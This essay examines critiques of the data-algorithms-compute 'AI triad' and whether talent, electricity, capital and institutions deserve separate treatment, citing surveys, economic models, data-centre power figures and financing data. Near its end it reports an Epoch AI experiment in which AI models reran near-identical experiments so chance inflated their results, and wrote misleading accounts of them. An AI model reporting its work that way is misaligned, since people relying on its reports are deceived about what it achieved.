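# Critiques of the AI triad for leaving out talent, energy, capital and institutions

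## The three-input model and the case for keeping it

The AI triad is a model in which a modern AI system's capabilities come from three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). The name comes from Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Computer scientists had long used the same division, and Buchanan offered it to policymakers as a way to think about AI. It has since become a common starting point for writing on AI policy, from chip export controls to development finance.

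Critics say the list is too short because AI also needs researchers, electricity and a great deal of money, and because what a country gets out of it depends on its companies, armed forces, agencies and laws. Some have proposed longer lists. But a factor they name might be missing from the model, already covered by one of its three inputs, or relevant to a question that Buchanan did not ask, such as why one army makes better use of the same software than another.

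### What the 2020 paper covers

Buchanan defines modern AI in 13 words: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data are the examples, algorithms are the procedures that find patterns in them, and compute is the calculating capacity that runs the procedures. The CSET paper illustrates this with GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. The company's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They devised an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to predict the next word in a sentence, then ran it for days on high-performance computers. Some of the resulting text struck 88 percent of readers as convincingly human.

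Engineers work at every stage of that story, but the triad doesn't include them. Part of the reason may be that Buchanan was contrasting machine learning with an older technology, expert systems, in which programmers wrote human knowledge into the machine by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on knowledge supplied by grandmasters. Machine learning systems get their knowledge from data instead, so a list of their inputs no longer includes experts. That explains why the triad leaves out people like the grandmasters, but not whether it should also leave out the engineers who build the systems.

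The triad was also meant to show policymakers what a government can fund, restrict or regulate for each input. In a companion article in Foreign Affairs, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan complained that policy debate gave enormous attention to data and algorithms but treated compute as a boring commodity, even though fast processors gave one nation leverage over another. The triad therefore began as a complaint about an omission, and anyone who now says that policymakers neglect electricity is making much the same argument that Buchanan made about chips.

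Buchanan's 2020 paper puts research talent, visas and education under algorithms, on the reasoning that better algorithms come from people who can invent them. The charge that the triad ignores talent is therefore only half right. Buchanan included talent, but under only one input, even though people also build datasets, design chips and run the training.

Energy, money and institutions have no comparable home. Buchanan gives a heading to each of the three inputs and another to what they mean for policymakers, and none to the other factors. Institutions are a slightly odd case, because the paper's whole audience is one: the US government is the party that pulls the levers, and its own competence is not among the inputs. (Buchanan has since moved some way towards the critics, tying the value of a lead in compute to energy, enforcement and government adoption in a late-2025 interview, ChinaTalk's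 *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.)

### Direct inputs, upstream inputs and conditions of use

The best defence of the triad is that it lists only the direct inputs to a training run, which reads data, executes an algorithm and performs calculations. Researchers, electricity and money are upstream inputs that affect the finished model through the data, algorithms or compute they help a developer get. Electricity fits this category less neatly because chips draw it during the run. A defender can answer that "compute" means working compute, since a chip without power performs no calculations.

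Conditions of use are a separate category because they determine what a country or firm gains from AI once it exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), systems that match human doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of physicians. The delay does not make the model worse at diagnosis, so it would be strange to count the regulator as an ingredient of the model, but an account of what patients gain should include the regulator.

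Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of this defence in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They call data, algorithms and compute the three "key technical inputs" and say that people "orchestrate" them. Their diagram of the triad shows human capital as necessary for all three inputs. One of their examples is the inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind modern language models, who worked with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had, so their skill contributed through the algorithm. The other is people who demonstrate tasks to a model or grade its answers, who contribute through the data.

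Sastry and colleagues are not entirely consistent, however. Elsewhere in the same paper they list human capital as a key input alongside the other three, and they note that people also operate the training process. That work is harder to fit into the triad, because two teams with identical data, code and chips might run the training with different degrees of skill. None of the three inputs would account for the difference unless "algorithms" includes know-how.

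These authors also prefer a short list because they want to find something that governments can regulate. Compute suits them because inspectors can detect and count it, sellers can withhold it, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. When they discuss measurement, they contrast compute with human capital. Adding "talent" as a fourth heading would add little for a regulator who needs something to measure.

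General accounts of AI progress also still use the triad. Bengio and colleagues, writing with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, name three drivers and give a growth rate for each. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, training datasets about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency between twofold and sixfold. Their definition of compute includes hardware, software and infrastructure. They discuss energy, chips and capital later, as possible bottlenecks. If revenue disappoints and investors pull back, they write, growth in training compute would slow substantially and capability gains would depend more on algorithms. Capital matters a great deal in that scenario, but it affects progress through compute.

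Google DeepMind researchers reason in the same way. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) credit past progress to compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, and only then ask whether power, chip production or investors' willingness to spend could stop those inputs from growing. But when they argue that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly, they name computation and research effort as the inputs. This seems reasonable, because the first list describes what goes into a model and the second describes what a field uses to make better ones. It also means that researchers who accept the triad will put labour back on the list when they ask about the pace of progress.

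Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, use the model for another purpose, to work out how low- and lower-middle-income countries can pay for AI capacity. They treat data, algorithms and compute as the things to fund, and talent and governance as "essential enablers". They say human capital cuts across all three pillars and needs its own analysis. Yet their comparison of nine global funds, including the vaccine alliance Gavi, leads them to suggest that institutional design may matter more than the amount of money. They present this as a hypothesis because there is no long-run evidence on AI funds yet. The triad can evidently still serve as a list of what to fund, even for people who suspect that something outside it determines whether the funding works.

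### The defence as a nested model

The argument is easier to examine as a set of functions inside one another. This version is an illustration and contains no estimates:

$$\text{capability} = F(C, D, A)$$

$$A = G(L, E) \qquad C = H(K, P, M)$$

Capability depends on usable compute $C$, data $D$ and algorithms $A$. Algorithms depend on researchers $L$ and experimental compute $E$, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. Usable compute depends on chips $K$, power $P$ and money $M$. This is a simplification, since money pays for chips, power and salaries, and people also make datasets.

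Even so, the sketch shows that adding electricity to the top line would count it twice, because $C$ already includes it. A ranking of countries that added separate scores for compute and electricity, for example, would count the same power station in both.

It also shows how the short list can hide a bottleneck. Suppose a company owns enough chips for 100 units of compute but has enough electricity for only 60. Its usable compute is 60, and buying more chips won't raise it. An analyst who counts only chips will miss the shortage. Measuring usable compute reveals it, but the analyst still has to look inside $H$ to learn that the company needs a grid connection.

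Compute is both a direct input to training AI models and an input to the research that improves algorithms. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. So when algorithmic progress slows, the cause may be a shortage of compute rather than a shortage of researchers.

Economists who model AI progress have arrived at a similar structure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. This holds only if algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale of training. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and AI systems can supply some of that effort. The model measures their contribution by the amount of compute running them, adjusted for how capable they are. To the extent that AI does the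 research, companies can buy part of what critics call talent as compute.

Estimates differ a lot on how much an analyst loses by leaving out human researchers. The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. It implies that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of AI "time horizons", the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A rough calculation that adds human labour changes the drop from 50% to about 45%, so the omission makes little difference to that question.

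*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives labour a much bigger role. In its model of research output, labour has an elasticity of 0.8 and compute 0.2, so 1% more labour yields about 0.8% more output, while 1% more compute yields about 0.2% more. The paper still treats Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, as the primary driver of AI progress. The two findings are compatible because compute has grown so much faster than the workforce. In an invented example where compute doubles five times while the number of researchers doubles once, compute multiplies output by 2 and labour by about 1.7. An input can therefore account for most past growth even if a 1% increase in it adds less output than a 1% increase in the other. This is one reason why historians of AI progress and people who hire for AI labs may disagree about what matters most.

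Adding researchers does not bring proportional gains either, at least in models where parallel projects duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect, so in its model doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

The biggest unknown is whether compute can stand in for researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is high, a lab that is short of people can make up for it by running more experiments. If $\sigma$ is near zero, the lab needs people and compute in fixed proportions, so a surplus of either is useless. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), got both results from limited data. In their baseline model, compute and researchers were strong substitutes. A second model, which accounted for the growing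 size of experiments at the frontier, put $\sigma$ at about zero. The difference matters because a shortage of researchers can hold back a lab rich in compute only if compute cannot easily replace them.

### Three tests for a missing factor

The weakness of the nested defence is that it can accommodate any omitted factor. Anything that affects a model's capabilities must do so through what the training run uses, so a defender can always classify it under one of the three inputs. Skilled staff become part of "algorithms" and a reliable grid becomes part of "compute". This makes the triad true by definition and not much use to a government deciding what to build. Three tests guard against this.

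- The shortage test: can the factor be the binding constraint, the one whose scarcity limits progress now, while data, algorithms and compute all look plentiful?
- The counting test: does one of the three inputs already include it?
- The lever test: does it have policy levers of its own, separate from those for the input it feeds?

The analyst has to fix an outcome before applying the shortage test. Slow hospital approvals, for example, can be the binding constraint on what patients gain from AI without affecting what AI can do. Whether inputs "look plentiful" also depends on what the analyst counts. Electricity passes the test if compute is measured by the chips in a warehouse, but not if only chips that are switched on count.

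The counting test identifies factors that have been counted twice, but that alone doesn't justify leaving a factor off a policymaker's list. Electricity is plainly part of usable compute, but a government needs generators and transmission lines to fix a power shortage and a supplier to fix a chip shortage.

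## The argument for talent as a separate input

The same reasoning applies to people. An analyst can count researchers as part of "algorithms", but a country short of researchers needs university places and visas, which would not relieve a shortage of chips. Analysts at CSET, which had published Buchanan's paper, later made this argument too. At a CSET event in May 2023, the research analyst Micah Musser called the triad a useful way to find targets for policy but said it leaves out talent. Musser agreed with Buchanan that talent is closely linked to algorithms but argued that all three inputs depend on people, since large workforces label data and advances in chips require skilled workers.

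Musser mainly objected to what governments had done with the idea. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended building up domestic chipmaking, tightening export controls and winning a global competition for talent. The hardware proposals soon became policy, with about $50 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and new export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Musser saw no comparable effort to admit more skilled immigrants. Some policymakers told Musser they couldn't tell their boss that talent, and especially immigration, deserved more attention. A belief that compute drives everything gave them a reason to avoid the subject.

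### The 2022 survey

Musser's evidence came from a survey of US AI researchers, which Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) published as a CSET data brief. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more fully. The survey team built a list of about 31,000 contacts: 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. Most invitations went out in June 2022. The team received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

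Ninety percent of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because few researchers would say that their most significant project took little skill, and an input can be essential without being scarce.

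A question about money comes closer to the shortage test. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. But the answer depends on what people already get for free. Among the academics, 82% used computers on their own premises, which their institutions had often already paid for, so they might well spend extra money on staff.

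The survey also covered what had forced respondents to change their plans over the previous two years. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They had revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers, and 76% had revised a project at least sometimes for lack of compute.

Gelles and colleagues then asked about AI as a whole. The table gives the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress over the past decade, or would drive it over the next.

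| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| More compute | 59% | 40% |

These answers are awkward for the talent argument because "more researchers" ranked last for the next decade, below even compute, which had fallen sharply. (In Musser's talk, compute was last.) Perhaps respondents thought the field needed better researchers rather than more of them. The factor that rose most was better algorithms, which in 2022 meant better ideas from people. That fits Buchanan's decision to put talent under algorithms about as well as it fits the case for treating talent as a fourth input.

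### Whose shortage the survey measured

Two thirds of the complete responses came from academics, and fewer than 2% of the people on the list replied. Musser answered that many of the addresses were probably out of date and that the number of replies mattered more than the response rate. A large number of replies reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the people who replied differ from those who didn't. Researchers also have an interest in saying that researchers are important. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, CSET itself warned about this.

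A bigger problem is that researchers choose projects they have enough compute for. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A question about rejected projects leaves out the ones researchers never considered, so it will understate how much compute limits a field. The respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about running short of it, and the academics among them worried most.

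Gelles and colleagues accept that a lack of compute was holding back progress towards more general models, but they say that this affected a small minority of researchers. At the CSET event, the moderator, Tim Hwang, asked Musser what if that minority is doing the most important work. Musser replied that governments usually fund science broadly and avoid guessing which line of research will succeed. I have no objection to that as a principle for science funding, but it doesn't explain what limits the most capable models.

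 The survey also predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and language models have since become far more central to the field.

A later and larger survey produced a different ranking. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Respondents to one question estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. They thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least.

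The comparison isn't fair, though. If the price of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys 32 times as much after a decade. With half as many halvings, it would buy only about 5.7 times as much. On this reading, respondents were comparing a cut of more than 80% in compute per dollar with a 50% cut in researcher effort. Grace and colleagues also received more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. They conclude that all the inputs contributed substantially, and that the fairly even spread of answers counts against the idea that cheap computing dominates.

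Another way to weigh people against compute is to compare spending on each. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* bases its labour elasticity of 0.8 on the share of value added that goes to staff in US research and development organisations, which is about 80%. The calculation assumes that an input's share of income equals its weight in production. By the same method, a lab that spent four dollars on compute for every dollar of salary would have elasticities of 0.8 for compute and 0.2 for labour. A figure from ordinary research organisations may therefore be a poor guide to a company that trains frontier models. A small wage bill also wouldn't prove that the staff are easy to replace.

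### Immigration and education

Talent does better on the lever test. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, an opinion article in The Hill, Musser proposed education and workforce programmes for the medium term and higher caps on skilled immigration for the short term, neither of which adds chips. Some researchers in the CSET survey also linked immigration to talent, and one described foreign students who do excellent doctoral work in the US and then struggle to stay. In a separate CSET survey, *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources*, some people with US doctorates in AI named visa sponsorship when asked what else the country needed to build its talent pool. These comments show where researchers see an obstacle, but they don't measure how much faster AI would progress without it.

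Talent policies take effect more slowly than compute policies. An audience member at the CSET event pointed out that export controls can change an industry overnight. Musser conceded that immigration reform would take a few years to work, but didn't think the US was in a crisis that called for anything faster. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* takes the opposing view that compute deserves special treatment because it is scarce, concentrated and controllable, as oil and steel capacity once were.

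Compute policy and talent policy also affect each other. Hwang suggested that rare and powerful computing clusters might attract researchers to the US, in which case buying compute is partly a talent policy. Musser agreed, but added that this works only if the visa caps leave room for them.

### Replacing researchers with experiments

To estimate how easily compute can replace researchers, Whitfill and Wu describe research effort with a standard formula from economics:

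$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labour, $\gamma$ sets their relative weight and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula applies for any positive $\sigma$ except 1, where a simpler version applies.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, each starts at 1, and the lab then loses half its researchers. If $\sigma$ is 2.58, the lab can restore its research effort with about 62% more compute. If $\sigma$ is 1, it must double its compute. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 or lower, no amount of compute will make up the loss.

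Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and a lab that can easily substitute compute for employees should respond by using much more compute per employee. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute.

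Their other model counts experiments near the scale of the best current AI models instead of raw compute. As AI models grow, each experiment needs more computing power, and its price has risen faster than wages. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for the split between research and training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. They say the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

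They also treat all labour as equal in quality, which leaves out much of what people mean by talent. Their own account suggests how skill could matter. A researcher who can predict how a large model will behave from a run one thousandth of its size can do a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size run would use. Skill of that kind saves compute but doesn't show up in a headcount.

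In ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim said that the naive answer to what produces better algorithms is "Talent", but that it also depends on how hard you push people. For comparison, he pointed to ordinary software, which has become bloated and less efficient over time. The same researchers may find more efficient methods when they have less compute to spare.

### Replacing researchers with AI systems

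A lab can also use compute to run AI systems that do some of the research. How far this reduces the need for people depends on the tasks left for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a possible labour bottleneck if AI can help with only some parts of research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as the technology improves, but the tasks complement one another, so the remaining human tasks can hold back the rest.

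Suppose a project consists of ten equally long tasks and AI takes over eight of them. If compute is plentiful, the staff can put all their time into the other two and finish up to five times as many projects. People would do a much smaller part of the work, but their time would still limit how fast it gets done, so going faster would require more people, better people or AI that can do the last two tasks.

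The strongest evidence that AI is already adding to research labour comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

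If METR is right, the result partly supports the talent critics, because adding research labour would not have sped things up so much unless labour had been scarce. But Anthropic got the extra labour by running models on chips, which weakens the case for counting talent separately from compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the speed-up rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, since more labour helped without an immediate compute bottleneck. Davidson still thinks such a bottleneck could appear later, and attributes some of the speed-up to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results.

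METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a smaller experiment, measured the saving in human time more directly. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task with a clear measure of success.

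AI systems do worse when success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

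Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. The benchmark was a recent human-invented method, unseen by either model, in which an AI learns from its previous mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance make their methods look better, and their write-ups of the results were misleading.

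Newer models that had apparently memorised the human method still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. This was one research problem, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement. For now, experts have to check each result, which takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save them.

The CSET survey counted researchers and programmers together as "talent", but AI may not replace them at the same rate. A lab can now use compute to do a good deal of its programming, but it is harder to use compute to replace the judgement needed to choose a research question or notice that a promising result is just noise.

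## The argument for energy and capital as separate inputs

A lab that replaces programmers with AI systems needs more chips, and the chips need electricity. Some critics think electricity has become harder to get than chips. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on expanding US computing capacity.

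Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, but the equipment that connects them to the grid can take longer. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that buyers of transformers, which convert electricity from one voltage to another, waited 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and now wait four or five years. Developers had planned 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity for 2026, and nearly half of it was facing delay or cancellation. The utility AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centres.

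### A million chips on a one-gigawatt connection

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts available to its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 to 40% at peak. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

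Suppose a company owns one million chips and each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Running them all takes 1.5 gigawatts. If the grid connection supplies only 1 gigawatt, the number of chips that can run is

$$\min\left(1{,}000{,}000,\ \frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.5\ \text{kW per chip}}\right)\approx 667{,}000$$

An analyst who counts chips will overestimate the company's usable computing power by 50%. That is the simple case, since the company might lose less by running all the chips at reduced power. The numbers are invented but plausible. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that in late 2025 Stargate Abilene was running about 100,000 chips on more than 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip.

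In practice, few chips may be sitting in warehouses for lack of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a site waiting for power may not have received any. A count of running chips would then be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why the company had installed so few.

### Electricity in the United States and China

The US added 53 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and developers planned another 86 gigawatts for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). About 15 of the 53 gigawatts were batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

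China added far more. Its total capacity rose by 16.1% to 3,890 gigawatts in 2025, according to official figures reported in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). That implies an increase of about 540 gigawatts, mostly from solar and wind. The increase overstates China's lead in electricity output, because solar panels produce nothing at night. Wind and solar accounted for 47.3% of China's capacity but only 22% of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). But China's thermal capacity alone, mostly coal, grew by more than the US added from all sources combined. It rose 6% to just over 1,500 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), which implies an increase of about 85 gigawatts.

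After touring China's AI hubs in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with the strained American grid. But Ma has also pointed out that China's AI infrastructure relies heavily on domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Plentiful electricity has not given China comparable compute. Electricity limits a country only once it has chips to power, so a ranking of countries by power supply would be a poor guide to who can train the largest models.

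### Why a small electricity bill can hide a shortage

Besides treating power as part of compute, defenders of the triad can point out that electricity is a small part of the cost of developing a model. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Energy accounted for 2 to 6% of the total.

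A company can lose far more from going without electricity than electricity's share of its costs suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt US data centre that earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity and spends less than 5% of its revenue on electricity. A month without power would therefore save the owner less than $10 million on electricity but cost nearly $200 million in revenue.

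Higher prices don't end the shortage right away, because a developer who offers double the market rate still has to wait for the transformer and the transmission line. In the Carnegie model, the cost of waiting is higher than several costs that get more attention from policymakers.

| Change at a 100-megawatt US data centre | Value lost over 12 years |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
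| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The site is worth about $10 billion over its life, so a year's delay costs about 5.5% of its value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is proprietary. The gap between the first two rows is small enough that other assumptions might reverse it, but only a very large change would make electricity prices matter more than access to electricity.

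They also estimated that a major developer typically takes 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the US, 34 in the UK and 42 in Germany. These figures include sites that generate their own power, so the wait for a grid connection alone is often longer, and can be five years or more in the UK outside Scotland. A one-year delay would drop the US from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model.

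### Going around the grid

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can generate electricity themselves. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide published by Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) gives the example of xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Ostrovsky accepts that grid connections have been a bottleneck but thinks the US will "probably" produce enough electricity, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the power. Data centres could also cut their use when demand on the grid peaks. A reduction of 0.25% over the year could free 76 gigawatts of existing capacity, though Ostrovsky says operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

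Other Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Growth since then gives them some support. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Power shortages haven't stopped the largest projects. They may still have slowed total growth, since the companies with the most money and the best sites will be the last to run short of power.

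On-site generation also faces delays. In *Fossil fuel generation pipeline rebounds while new clean generation slows* (DiGangi, 2026), a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) says turbine shortages are making new gas plants more expensive and slower to build. EDF campaigns against fossil fuels, so it has a reason to stress the difficulties, but buyers can easily confirm a turbine shortage.

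It is still disputed how much of the problem is grid connections and how much is generation. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the US has enough electricity and the difficulty is getting it to the data centres. That may be less true in some regions in a few years. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, holds auctions to secure capacity for future years. Its auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability requirement, according to EconoTimes (2026).

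Money also can't always overcome local opposition. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed turbines for its first Colossus data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules among the tightening constraints on US construction. A developer can offer to pay for grid upgrades or cleaner equipment, but a higher bid for the land won't help if the community still refuses. How much this limits national capacity depends on how easily developers can find other sites.

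Some sceptics expect too much construction rather than too little. The energy analyst Lovins (2025) warned that speculation about AI risked an overbuild costing at least $100 billion. He recalled that American coal companies predicted in 1999 that computing would use half of the country's power by 2020, which proved wildly wrong. McKinsey's *Powering AI* considers an overbuild unlikely, partly because about a third of respondents to a McKinsey survey said they were scaling up AI, but that is weak evidence for building power plants that will run for decades.

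Revenue is better evidence of demand. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Lovins could still be right about the 2030s, since the country can be short of grid connections today and have too many power stations later.

Electricity therefore passes the shortage test in the US, at least for companies that could get more chips than they can power. It fails the counting test because common measures of compute already include it. Epoch AI, for example, ranks data centres by their megawatts. The lever test is the best argument for giving energy its own heading in a policy document. Faster permits, shorter connection queues and more transformer factories all raise usable compute without producing more chips, and the officials responsible for them usually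 don't work on semiconductor policy.

### What it costs to compete

The argument for treating capital as a separate input is that money buys the chips, power and staff, so access to finance decides who can compete. In the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, computing hardware made up 47 to 64% of development costs, and research staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49%. The staff figures are rough because Cottier and colleagues inferred them from lists of contributors and assumed how much time each person had spent on the project. They also left out the cost of acquiring data and of data centre infrastructure beyond the training cluster.

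Those percentages use amortised costs, which count only the value that hardware loses while a company uses it for the project. The up-front cost is much larger. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run used up about $40 million of hardware value and energy, but that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. A company that wanted to train the same model had to raise 20 times the amortised cost or rent hardware from a cloud provider that had already bought it. Finance therefore matters separately from cost, because two companies might face the same $40 million expense when only one can raise the $800 million.

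Spending has since grown so much that the old percentages may no longer hold. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That includes serving customers as well as research and training. Unless the wage bill has grown as quickly, staff now account for a smaller share of spending.

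The cloud companies that own most of the infrastructure are spending even more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had capital expenditures of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. For most of the boom, companies like these could pay for construction with the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by those four and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

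### Who can raise the money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the million-chip site above would cost $75 billion. The Information cited Huang's estimate in an article that called capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck. The article introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI computing power and must keep raising money to expand.

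Epoch AI came to the opposite conclusion by studying how Anthropic pays for its infrastructure. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it. Companies created for the purpose owe most of this debt, so Anthropic can use the equipment without buying it. One company borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the lease payments. Others have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

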